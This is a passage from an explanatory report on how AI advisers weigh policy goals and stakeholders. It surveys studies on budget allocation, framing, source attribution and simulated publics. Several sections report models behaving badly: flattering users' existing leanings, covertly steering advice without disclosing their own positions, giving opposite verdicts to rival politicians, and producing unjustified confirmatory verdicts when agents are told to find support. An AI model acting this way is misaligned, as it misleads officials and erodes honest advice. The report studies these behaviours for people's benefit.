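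The differences between models are easier to trust, because all four had the same list. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6 per cent of the budget and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 per cent. The developer's country was a poor predictor of which models would have similar budgets. Claude, from an American company, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese one, had the most similar budgets, with a correlation of 0.99 across the spending lines for Spain. GPT-4o differed from the others because it spread the money more evenly.

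Claude was also the only model that changed its budget much between the two countries. It put pensions first for Spain, where the prompt stressed rapid ageing and underfunded long-term care, and health first for Germany. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced almost the same budget for both, which is worrying in a tool meant to advise a particular government.

A single answer can also mislead. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24 per cent across six identical requests. An official who asked once could have received either figure, along with a justification for it.

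### What models notice in a bill

A model can also influence a decision by leaving things out of a summary. In the Harvard study *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) had six commercial models score AI laws and policies on five dimensions: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Each dimension had its own list of weighted criteria, 31 in all. The models scored each criterion from 0 for "not addressed" to 100 for a central, enforceable requirement.

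*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (2026), an article by the same team, reports that Grok put more than 70 per cent of its weight on a single dimension per bill, and more than 80 per cent over a third of the time. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise that a policy had several aims. For example, in the Biden administration's rule on which countries could buy advanced American AI, ChatGPT and Claude picked out the provisions on cybersecurity, compliance and audits, while Grok treated the rule mainly as an export control.

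The contrast is smaller in the five documents for which the working paper prints every model's scores. Grok 4.1's leading dimension takes 61 per cent of its total score on average, against 56 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 52 per cent for GPT-5.2. On SB 53, California's AI safety law, Grok's scores were very concentrated, with 81 per cent on safety. On the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, they were no more concentrated than GPT-5.2's, and Grok gave civil and human rights 60 points where GPT-5.2 gave 29. Five documents are a small sample, but they suggest that Grok's concentration on one dimension varies a good deal from one law to another.

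Carvão and colleagues say that commercial models "flatten" policies. They compare these models with their own scoring system, which measures how closely the wording of a law resembles the wording of each criterion. That system spreads its scores much more evenly, but an even spread can be wrong. It gives the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, 41.2 for antitrust and 40.7 for national security, although a narrower result with zero for national security would be right.

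These scores measure what a text covers, not what ought to count. They still matter because an official can't weigh an audit requirement that the summary left out. The article sensibly advises agencies to record the model and version they used and how they prompted it.

### The beneficiaries' vocabulary

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticizes the wording language models use. When its author discussed a health insurance regulation with Claude, Claude described a stricter requirement to cover mental health care as a "value-add". The author objected that this phrase leaves out people who don't want the cover but whose premiums rise because of the requirement.

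Claude agreed. It said that most writing on health insurance regulation uses "the beneficiaries' vocabulary", in which a mandate is a "protection", the lack of one is a "gap" and its repeal is an "erosion". Claude said it had picked up the habit from that writing.

The complaint about "value-add" is fair. People who pay higher premiums count in any ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and describing the mandate as pure gain leaves them out before the analysis starts. An official could easily miss this because "value-add" looks like a summary of the facts.

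The explanation is much weaker evidence. It comes from one conversation, in which the author had already pointed out the pattern and asked whether Claude valued some humans less than others. Models tend to fit their answers to what the user seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy, and Claude might have confessed just as fluently to the opposite slant if a user had complained of it. A model also can't inspect the text it was trained on. Claude's account is plausible, but a better test would compare how models describe many regulations, including some whose critics write more than their supporters do.

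Claude's corrected version wasn't neutral either, because it called the mandate a "compelled purchase" for some people, as an opponent would. More usefully, Claude also proposed stating who must do what, who pays and who receives. That gives an official both sides without loaded words like "protection" or "compelled".

### How far a recommendation can move

A default matters less if the user can easily change it. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that post-training limits how far users can change it. The behavioural feasible set is the range of recommendations that users can realistically get from a model once its developer has finished training it. Instructions can change which of these recommendations the model gives, but on Park's account they can't widen the range.

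To make this precise, suppose a model faces a choice between options A and B. Asked neutrally many times, it recommends B with probability p₀. After the user adds some context, it recommends B with probability p. Park measures the distance between the two with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

d(p ‖ p₀) = p ln(p ÷ p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − p₀))

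The result is zero if the context changes nothing, and it grows as p moves away from p₀. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. The feasible set contains every p for which this distance is at most κ, a "deviation budget" that depends mainly on the developer's training.

A recommendation reverses when p falls below one half. If the model starts out in favour of B, the distance grows steadily as p falls, so the shortest route to a reversal ends just past one half. Putting p = ½ into the formula gives the smallest budget that could allow one:

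κ ≥ ½ ln(½ ÷ p₀) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − p₀)) = −½ ln(4p₀(1 − p₀))

If the model recommends B 90 per cent of the time, 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.36, and the threshold is 0.51 nats. At 99 per cent it is 1.61 nats, and at 99.9 per cent it is 2.76. A model that starts at exactly 50 per cent needs no budget. The formula gives the distance to a reversal, but nobody outside the company can observe the budget, so Park had to push the models and see what happened.

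### Twenty business decisions

Park wrote 20 business dilemmas. In one, tests on a food product show contamination that is rising but still below the legal limit. Option A is to continue production and monitor the contamination, and option B is to halt production and find the source. In every dilemma, option B fits the values that developers say they train for, such as safety, honesty and privacy, while option A serves a legitimate business aim.

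Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with no added context. It then answered under pressure from shareholders demanding immediate cost cuts, looming bankruptcy, or competitors who had already chosen A. Park counted a reversal when a model that had favoured B at the start chose B less than half the time under pressure.

| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured B at the start | Reversals under pressure |
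|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before post-training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after post-training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The two versions of Llama, an openly available Meta model, provide the best evidence on causes in any of these studies because they share the same underlying network and differ only in post-training. Post-training gave Llama a strong preference for B and made it much harder to shift.

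However, the 66.7 per cent figure overstates how responsive the original version was. Even in the ten dilemmas where it favoured B, it chose B only 58 per cent of the time on average, close to an even split. In a dilemma about a promotion shortlist, its share for B fell from 52 to 48 per cent when competitors had chosen A. That counts as a reversal, but with 50 answers, chance alone could easily produce it. An adviser with no view is easily swayed, which isn't the kind of flexibility an organisation wants.

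The commercial models GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 never reversed on physical safety or honesty. On the welfare of third parties, such as suppliers' workers, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78 per cent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11 per cent. Some of this rigidity is welcome, since few officials would want an adviser that recommends a misleading forecast because shareholders are impatient. Rigidity is more of a problem in dilemmas where reasonable people disagree, such as whether to switch from a lawful supplier to a more expensive one with better working conditions.

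### Whether better prompting would help

Park's experiment doesn't establish his or her conclusion that organisations face a problem that "better prompting cannot resolve". The added context was only a sentence or two, and the models had to answer with a single letter, so they had no room to set out reasons. Park kept the prompts simple on purpose to capture default behaviour, which is sensible for that aim but leaves the limits of prompting untested. An official's brief could run to several pages and explain the legal duties, the evidence and whose interests should come first.

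The models were also small. Llama 3.1 8B is tiny by commercial standards, and GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the cheaper versions in their families. All 20 dilemmas concern companies, so none requires a model to weigh commuters' interests against residents', or taxpayers' against patients'. Shareholder pressure is also a poor substitute for an instruction from an elected minister.

GPT-5 mini's results count against the strong claim. It chose B in all 50 neutral runs of every dilemma, which by Park's formula puts a reversal at least 0.66 nats away. Yet when warned of bankruptcy, it went from always making long-term contractors employees to never doing so. Claude Haiku 4.5 also reversed in that case, but in no other. The two models had identical baselines and very different reversal rates, so a department can't predict from a model's default alone how easily instructions will change its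 choices. It has to test the model with the kind of instruction it plans to give.

### From shareholders to customers

Park's other experiment tested which stakeholders models put first. For each of eight business decisions, such as where to cut costs, the model ranked five requests, one each from shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability advocates. Park ran this experiment only on the two versions of Llama and collected 400 rankings from each.

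Before post-training, Llama ranked shareholders first 69 per cent of the time and customers 8 per cent. Afterwards, it ranked shareholders first 28 per cent of the time and customers 42 per cent. Park also converted the rankings into weights and added up how far they lay from an equal 20 per cent each. This total only fell from 0.32 to 0.30, so post-training changed which group Llama most often ranked first but left the weights about as unequal as before.

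This clearly shows that post-training can change whose interests a model prioritises, but it can't show whom GPT or Claude would favour. The original Llama's ranking isn't natural or unbiased either, since its preference for shareholders presumably came from the text it was trained on.

### Differences between developers, and between their own models

The studies give good evidence that models apply their own priorities when nobody supplies any, and that a department choosing a model is partly choosing how policy goals are weighted. They give much weaker evidence about what "Claude" or "GPT" values in general. In Chupilkin's stimulus questions, high unemployment counted 42 points against a package with Claude Sonnet 3.5 but 12 with Claude Haiku, and 36 points with GPT-4o but 17.5 with GPT-4o mini. These gaps between models from the same company are as wide as the gaps between companies. A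 department that moves to a cheaper version of the same model may therefore get different advice, and the same could happen when the developer releases an update.

Even a single model's priorities may not be stable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested had a measurable default attitude to risk when the instruction left the trade-off open, but that it shifted with how the options were presented. A default that shifts this way is hardly a value in the sense that a stakeholder's concern for fairness is.

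The studies also don't show a single political slant. In Chupilkin's study, the models gave a lot of weight to equality and jobs. In the budget study, the models gave employment more than the benchmark but gave pensions much less, and a left-leaning adviser would be unlikely to cut pensions.

### Why unequal weights aren't errors

Equal weights depend on how someone drew up the list, as they did when the city averaged its three groups' scores, so they are not a neutral standard, and a departure from them isn't necessarily bias. If Park had added suppliers as a sixth group, an equal share would have fallen from 20 to 16.7 per cent. In Chupilkin's experiment, equal effects would have meant treating 1.5 percentage points of growth as worth the same as 30 points of public debt. That exchange rate follows from the experiment's design, and few economists would defend it.

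Giving stakeholders' interests unequal weight is often right. When contamination in a food product is rising, for example, almost any ethical view puts the health of the people who eat it ahead of the shareholders' next dividend.

Calling a model's priorities mistaken requires a standard to judge them by, such as the official's instructions, the law or the facts. Whether the pensions result of 15 per cent is a mistake therefore depends on the question. It would be a serious mistake in a plan for next year's Spanish budget, because pensions reflect promises to people who paid contributions for decades. If the question were what a country with no such promises should fund, 15 per cent would be an opinion that some voters would share.

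A model that puts jobs ahead of growth has made no error that an economist could correct. But a minister elected on a promise of growth would need to tell the model about that promise, and then check whether the recommendation had changed.

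## How wording, audience and source change the recommendation

Telling a model about a minister's election promise should change its recommendation. But the recommendation can also change, usually without anyone intending it, if the request reveals the minister's party, uses a loaded name for the policy or mentions who made an argument. In Park's business dilemmas, adding a sentence or two of commercial pressure reversed a quarter of GPT-5 mini's recommendations.

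### People and research teams

People are also sensitive to wording. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600. One programme would save 200 people. The other had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the first. A second group chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, and the second offered a one in three chance that nobody would die. Of this group, 78 per cent chose the gamble.

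Each programme saves 200 lives on average. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people avoid risk when an outcome looks like a gain and accept risk when it looks like a loss. But the two descriptions may not mean quite the same thing, because "200 people will be saved" may suggest at least 200. It is often hard to change the wording without also changing the meaning.

Analysts can also reach different answers from the same data. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 research teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they were and nine did not, according to *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026). The teams had adjusted for different variables and used different statistical models, and many of those choices were reasonable.

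In a larger 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' written conclusions. Teams with similar results could therefore report different conclusions to a minister.

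### AI analysts with the same data

AI agents that write and run their own analysis code have made such exercises cheap. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes one in which 150 agents tested six hypotheses about a stock market fund for $1,558 in about 25 hours. Researchers can also change one sentence in an agent's instructions and see how its conclusions change, which they can't do with a human analyst.

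Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, returned to the question of how immigration affects support for welfare. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given the pro-immigration paragraph tended to report that immigration raised support for welfare, while those given the anti-immigration paragraph tended to report that it lowered support. The gap between the two groups was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views.

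The gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents saw their results. For example, two agents found almost the same negative effect with a simple model, and each responded in a way that could appear in a respectable paper. The anti-immigration agent treated the effect as a consistent finding, while the pro-immigration agent decided that differences between countries had probably distorted it and added controls for them.

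Reading the final reports revealed little. Across this and three other questions, another AI model reviewed 160 reports and passed 86 per cent of them. Human experts read summaries of 40 of the reports, and most reviewers found no major error in 31. Miao and colleagues suggest comparing each result with the range that other defensible analyses would produce. By that measure, 13.5 per cent of the human teams' analyses in the immigration study fell among the most extreme 5 per cent of such results.

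Two other experiments suggest that a stated belief matters less than an instruction. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the same immigration question. Giving the agents an anti-immigration view changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Telling them to look for results that supported the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code's verdicts in favour from 10 to 90 per cent. Its estimates barely changed, but it had left out the rule for turning them into a verdict.

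Bertran and colleagues found a similar pattern in almost 5,000 runs on three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. But agents encouraged to hunt for support found support 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told the hypothesis was implausible.

It is unclear why belief alone affected Miao's agents so much more. They saw 100 results and had to pick one, which may have given the belief more chances to influence the choice. The danger of asking for supporting evidence is clearer. An official who types "find evidence that the road charge will work" is giving much the same instruction as Alizadeh's team, and may get a confident verdict that the numbers don't justify.

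### Four ways to ask a contested question

Most officials will ask a chatbot for advice rather than a data analysis. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested how advice depends on the user's view and the model's. They used 220 questions with no correct answer. Fifty were about public policy, such as whether governments should cancel student debt, and the others covered moral dilemmas, etiquette, software choices and how far to trust AI. They asked six models each question in four ways, each time in a new conversation.

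1. In the forced choice, the model had to pick one of two sides. Its answers over six attempts determined what the researchers counted as its own position.
2. In advocacy, the user asked for the strongest argument for one side.
3. In the hypothetical version, the user had been asked the question, leaned towards one side and wanted help thinking it through.
4. In the advice version, the user also leaned towards one side but had to make the decision personally.

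The researchers ran the last three versions once for each side, with three attempts each. Two other models scored every reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means that the reply favoured the side the tested model had picked in the forced choice. Let a be the score when the user leans towards the model's side and b the score when the user leans against it. Pradhan and colleagues calculate two measures:

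own influence = (a + b) ÷ 2

ask influence = (a − b) ÷ 2

Suppose a model picks a road charge over a bus plan when forced to choose, and positive scores mean that a reply favours the charge. A user who leans towards the charge gets a reply that scores +3, and a user who leans towards the buses gets one that scores −2. Own influence is 0.5 and ask influence is 2.5, so the model mostly follows the user. If both replies scored +4, own influence would be 4 and ask influence would be zero.

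The table gives the results for the hypothetical version of the policy questions. The middle columns show the average reply to each kind of user, calculated by adding and subtracting the two measures.

| Model | Own influence | Ask influence | Reply if the user shares its position | Reply if the user opposes it | Replies with no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +3.3 | −2.7 | 25% |
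| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | +3.1 | −2.6 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | +2.9 | −2.6 | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | +2.9 | +0.1 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | +1.0 | −0.4 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.7 | −0.6 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra followed the user's preference. If a minister leaned towards the road charge and an opposition spokesperson towards the buses, each would probably get a stronger case for what they already thought. This sycophancy is awkward in policy advice because both politicians could say they had consulted the same AI.

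Grok pushed its own position. On student debt, all six of its replies began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. But its average reply to a user who disagreed was close to neutral. Since Grok almost always reached a verdict, it probably overruled these users on some questions and gave way on others.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. When forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 per cent of the policy questions and Claude on 4 per cent. Muse's replies had therefore left out strong positions, while Claude's positions were mostly weak.

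All six models could argue for either side when asked, with almost no trace of their own position. The usual industry test for political even-handedness resembles this task, so a model can pass it and still steer people who ask for advice. When users had to make the decision themselves, the models followed them somewhat less than when the decision was hypothetical, but the models' own positions had about as much influence.

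A model may reasonably follow a user's lean when it comes from the user's values, but should correct the user when it comes from a factual mistake. The users in this experiment gave no reason for their lean, so the scores can't separate respect for someone's values from agreement with a mistake.

### Steering without saying so

Pradhan and colleagues also checked whether the models presented their views as their own. In the hypothetical version, 31 per cent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, and 85 per cent of those never presented a view as the model's own. These figures cover all 220 questions. The models' own influence was weakest on public policy and more than four times as strong on moral dilemmas, so the problem may be smaller for an official than these overall figures suggest.

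When users leaned against the model's own position, 46 per cent of replies criticised them one-sidedly, compared with 16 per cent when users leaned towards it. The models also differed in how often they disclosed their own views when criticising users. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 42 per cent of its critical replies, GPT-5.6 Terra in 9 per cent, Grok in 1 per cent and Muse in none.

"Undisclosed" covers two kinds of reply. In the first, the opinion is clear but isn't labelled as one, as when Grok told a user, "No, governments should not cancel student debt at scale." The second kind is more worrying because the reply looks balanced but favours one side. Asked whether a small software team should keep its code in one place or several, Claude offered to test each user's view but favoured one place in both replies. It told a user who preferred several that the idea "deserves more scrutiny than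 it might be getting", and told a user who preferred one that this was a "good starting point".

A model can also follow the user while having a position it doesn't express. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal activity of the three models they could inspect. On policy questions, Ministral followed the user almost perfectly. Yet the probe predicted from Ministral's internal activity which side the model picked when forced to choose, with 88 per cent accuracy against a baseline of 53 per cent. When the researchers altered the internal activity to push against each model's own side, the advice reversed in two of the three models. The same change had almost no effect on advocacy.

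This suggests that training affects how much of a model's position appears in each kind of reply, and that a developer could make the model disclose that position. However, the evidence comes only from models with public weights, and at full strength the alteration garbled about half of Ministral's replies. A weaker version moved Ministral's advice in the same direction with far less damage.

Disclosure may do little to protect the reader. Pradhan and colleagues recommend it but cite research in which warnings changed people's opinion of a sycophantic system without reliably reducing its influence on them. With disclosure, an official would at least know when to ask for the strongest argument for the other side.

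The experiment used one English template for each way of asking, and the user always said which way they leaned. An official who asks a neutral question, or argues with the model for half an hour, might get different results. AI models did all the scoring, and nobody checked their scores against human ones.

### Loaded words and the user's politics

An official can reveal a leaning without stating it, because whoever writes a prompt about a policy has to choose a name for it. Opponents might call the policy a "congestion tax", while supporters might call it a "clean air charge".

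In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on pairs of questions about politics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The questions in each pair differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change in wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs among the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent among the three closed models.

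The open-weight models reversed in 24 per cent of pairs when they had to choose from five options, but in about 10 per cent when they wrote freely, which is closer to how officials use chatbots. The figure for free writing ranged from 8 to 20 per cent, depending on which AI model judged the replies. Among the closed models, GPT-6 Luna reversed in 21 per cent of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed in fewer than 1 per cent.

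Some of these reversals may be chance, because a few answers also changed when the researchers repeated an identical question. But chance can't explain why all ten models moved on average towards the side whose words the question used.

The models may also have been responding to a difference in meaning. Calling someone "illegal" makes a claim about their status that "undocumented" leaves out, so the terms aren't perfect synonyms, as the researchers admit. But neither word helps a model decide how many visas to issue.

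Loaded assumptions had a larger effect than loaded words. A question about immigration, for example, could mention either pressure on public services or the contribution to growth. Across all topics, opposing assumptions moved the answers apart by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 points for opposing words. In the multiple-choice version, though, the assumptions were separate statements, and a model could agree with both without contradiction, since immigration can strain hospitals and raise growth at the same time.

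Telling a model the user's politics also changed its recommendations. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference.

Measurements of a model's default priorities can depend on who the model thinks is asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 answers to political questionnaires, varying only who the questioner claimed to be. All six models leaned left when the questioner gave no identity, but the results varied with the identity given. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that an ordinary test of political bias partly measures how a model responds to the kind of person it thinks is testing it. A department whose staff routinely tell a chatbot which minister they work for may therefore get a different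 slant from the one researchers reported.

### Changing the politician

In one of AlgorithmWatch's small tests, a policy analyst asks a model to answer two emails before a German parliamentary hearing on AI. One is from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and the other is from the office of Friedrich Merz, a centre-right one. Both offices ask what the evidence most strongly supports and say they want to acknowledge uncertainty. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's that it favoured caution, both with "medium confidence".

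The emails differed in more than the politician's name. Esken's office said it supported strong regulation and worried about large companies entrenching their power, while Merz's office worried about the burden of compliance. The analyst had also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The test can't show how much the name, the stated worries and the instruction each contributed to the reversal. AlgorithmWatch also found cases where similar changes didn't cause a reversal.

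Some difference between the replies would have been reasonable. Strong rules might weaken dominant companies and also burden small ones, so a helpful reply could give each office the evidence on its own concern. But the question was which position had better support overall, and two opposite answers can't both be right. A new study in one office's email would be a reason for the model to change its assessment, but a party's opinion is not evidence about what regulation does.

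A single pair of answers is also weak evidence that changing the request changed the recommendation, because models' answers vary anyway. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that data analyses by language models differed even between runs with identical settings. An official comparing two answers needs to know how much answers to the same request vary.

### Changing the source

In AlgorithmWatch's other published example, a model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power from 0 to 1. When the argument was attributed to KOF, an economic research institute at a Swiss university, the model gave it 0.78. When the same argument was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power, the model gave it 0.58 and called the foundation's supposed position "highly implausible".

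Michele Loi, who worked on the AlgorithmWatch tests, reports in *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) that the argument scored 0.72 with no source named, so the foundation's name lowered the score more than the institute's name raised it. Claude Sonnet 4 rated all seven versions in turn within one conversation that included its earlier ratings, so some of the difference may come from comparing sources with one another. The rating didn't change in eight of the 26 runs in Loi's original audit, and Loi has since withdrawn several stronger claims based on that audit.

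A follow-up study avoided the main weakness by asking for each rating separately, collecting 2,976 ratings from six AI systems. GPT-6 Sol gave a national security argument an average of 0.64 when it came from College Republicans, but 0.36 when it came from CODEPINK, an anti-war group. It rated a civil rights argument almost the same for the two groups, at 0.72 and 0.74. A general bias against CODEPINK would have lowered both of its scores. Loi suggests that the ratings depended on how well the argument fitted the group, although the study doesn't prove this. The effect was small or absent in two systems, GPT-4o and an evaluator called Jev.

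Loi argues that ignoring sources altogether would be a mistake, because officials can't check every claim themselves and who makes a claim can be good evidence of whether it is true. An argument may deserve more trust when it goes against the speaker's usual position, since people rarely concede a point for no reason. In one run, the model's score for an argument to loosen Germany's limits on public debt rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for defending those limits.

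The models' scores combined judgments of whether the source really made the statement, whether the source is reliable and whether the argument is sound. If an anti-nuclear foundation appears to praise nuclear power, a useful adviser would tell the official to check the quotation, then judge the reasoning about emissions as it would for any other source. An official who sees only a lower score can't tell that it was lowered because the quotation seemed doubtful, and may reject a sound argument.

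### The order of the options

The order in which options are listed can affect a model's recommendation even if every word is neutral. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* describes an experiment in which twelve models chose between investments, each with an expected return and a measure of risk. When options A and B were identical, most models still strongly favoured one of the labels. This bias is harmless when the investments are identical, but it could decide which of two closely matched policies a model recommends.

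The researchers also added a third option that was plainly worse than one of the others. This should not have changed how strongly a model preferred A to B, but it changed the odds to some extent in every model. The models' rankings stayed fairly stable, and the models reliably rejected options that were worse on both risk and return. A bad third option is therefore unlikely to make a model recommend a poor policy, but it could change which one the model recommends if a road charge and a bus plan are almost level.

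These were single-letter answers about investments, and a model that writes out its reasons might do better. The study offset the effect of order by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results, and an official could easily do the same.

### Whether readers are influenced

A slanted answer matters more if it changes what the reader thinks. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,912 Americans. Some participants read Wikipedia summaries of two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and 1968 student protests over ethnic representation, while others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o. All participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

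| Summary | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a conservative slant | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o with no slant requested | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o with a liberal slant | 3.67 |

The default summaries moved readers' opinions by a tenth of a point compared with Wikipedia, about half as much as the deliberately liberal summaries did. The effect was small and wasn't statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Wikipedia isn't a neutral standard, so the difference doesn't show which source is fairer.

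The participants were also members of the public reading about history. An official who knows transport policy well may be harder to influence than they were, and one with ten minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject may be easier. The study does show that checking a summary for errors isn't enough, because every version was accurate.

### What should change with the request

An adviser's recommendation should follow the official's values while its account of the facts stays the same. Giving everyone the same answer would not help an official with a particular goal. The table applies this principle to a city's choice between a road charge and a bus plan.

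| Change in the request | What may change in the answer | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| The minister wants to protect low-income commuters | The recommendation, and which effects get most space | The traffic forecast and the costs |
| The briefing is for a minister from another party | The objections it prepares the minister for | Which claims the evidence supports |
| The prompt says "congestion tax" instead of "road charge" | The name used for the policy | The recommendation and the reasons |
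| An argument comes from a motoring group instead of a university | How far to trust figures that nobody can check | The assessment of the reasoning |
| The bus plan comes first on the list | The order of the discussion | The recommendation and the reasons |

The first row is the hardest to apply, because a new goal also changes which facts are relevant. A model told that the minister cares about poorer commuters should look up bus fares and the hours that hospital cleaners work, which it might otherwise leave out. Two briefings with different goals can therefore contain different facts without either being wrong, but they shouldn't contradict each other. If the charge is predicted to cut peak traffic by 20 per cent in one briefing and 10 per cent in the other, the official needs to find out why before using either.

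## Ways for an AI to learn or represent what stakeholders value

A minister can easily tell an AI adviser to protect low-income commuters, but finding out what those commuters want is harder, and the minister may not know. To bring their views into the advice, an official can describe their needs in the prompt, ask the model to role-play as commuters, give it comments that real commuters have written, or have it mediate a discussion among them.

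### Needs written into the prompt

RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025), a commentary by the decision scientist John Hollywood, describes a careful way to write needs into a prompt. The prompt gives the model the policy's general objectives, resource limits, the risks to reduce and the needs of particular groups. It also describes "virtual stakeholders", characters the model plays when it reviews a draft. The procedure imitates search methods from operations research, which improve a plan in small steps.

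1. Each virtual stakeholder assesses the current draft against its main concerns and suggests changes.
2. The model accepts the changes that make the draft meet the requirements better overall.
3. The virtual stakeholders review the new draft, and the cycle repeats.

Hollywood tried this on a strategy to reduce violent crime. The draft was much more detailed and closer to the evidence than the one the model wrote when simply asked for a strategy. Hollywood calls the work a very small pilot and considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people.

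The fuller report, RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), presents the method as approximately optimising a policy for stakeholders' needs, among other things. But these are the needs as stated in the prompt. Suppose the prompt describes residents of a violent district as wanting more police patrols, when many of them fear being stopped by the police as much as being robbed. Each cycle would then improve the draft for the residents described in the prompt rather than the real ones. The second step also requires the model to weigh one group's gains against another's, and the criterion "better overall" doesn't specify how.

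The method should still help an official check that a draft considers every need on the list. But the model will treat the list the same way whether it comes from a survey of residents, which is real evidence, or from the official's memory, which is a guess.

### Simulated stakeholders

A model can also answer as if it were a stakeholder. Given a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old cleaner who rents a flat and votes Labour, it predicts what that person would say. According to *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), venture-funded firms already sell "synthetic audiences" of this kind to predict how the public would react to a proposal.

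These simulated people are often caricatures. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10 per cent of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 per cent in models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5 per cent and up to 67 per cent. An official who asked a model to play conservative motorists might therefore miss those who would welcome a road charge.

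In other tests, the description hardly changes the answers. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) reports that replacing a simulated person's entire demographic identity moved the model's answers by less than 2 per cent of their error. If the answers were 20 points off, for example, they moved by less than 0.4 points. The shifts were not reliably towards the new group's real views, and the results were weakest for race. The two studies used different surveys, so they don't contradict each other, but together they leave an official unable to correct for the problem, because differences between simulated groups may be far too large or almost absent.

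Some results are more encouraging. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), a model predicted the average opinions of American demographic groups fairly well, though its accuracy fell towards either ideological extreme. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which models described the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulated its members. Asking a model what share of bus passengers would support a charge would therefore probably work better than having it invent 500 passengers and counting their votes.

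Predictions are better grounded when they start from a real person's answers. Gudiño-Rosero's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from volunteers who chose between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models further trained on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule that each volunteer always prefers the policies of the candidate on their own side of politics. Such a "digital twin" can reflect a left-wing voter's support for one of Bolsonaro's proposals, which a description of a typical left-wing voter would probably miss.

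### Predicting how households respond to policies

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict economic behaviour and expectations. It gave 13 models 32 tasks from six American household surveys. The models predicted each household's next answer from its background, its past answers and the state of the economy. Some tasks added a policy or a shock, such as the 2008 stimulus payments or a job loss. One task was to predict how people said tax and benefit changes would affect them.

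For tasks with numerical answers, Huang and colleagues divided each model's error by the error of a simple forecast:

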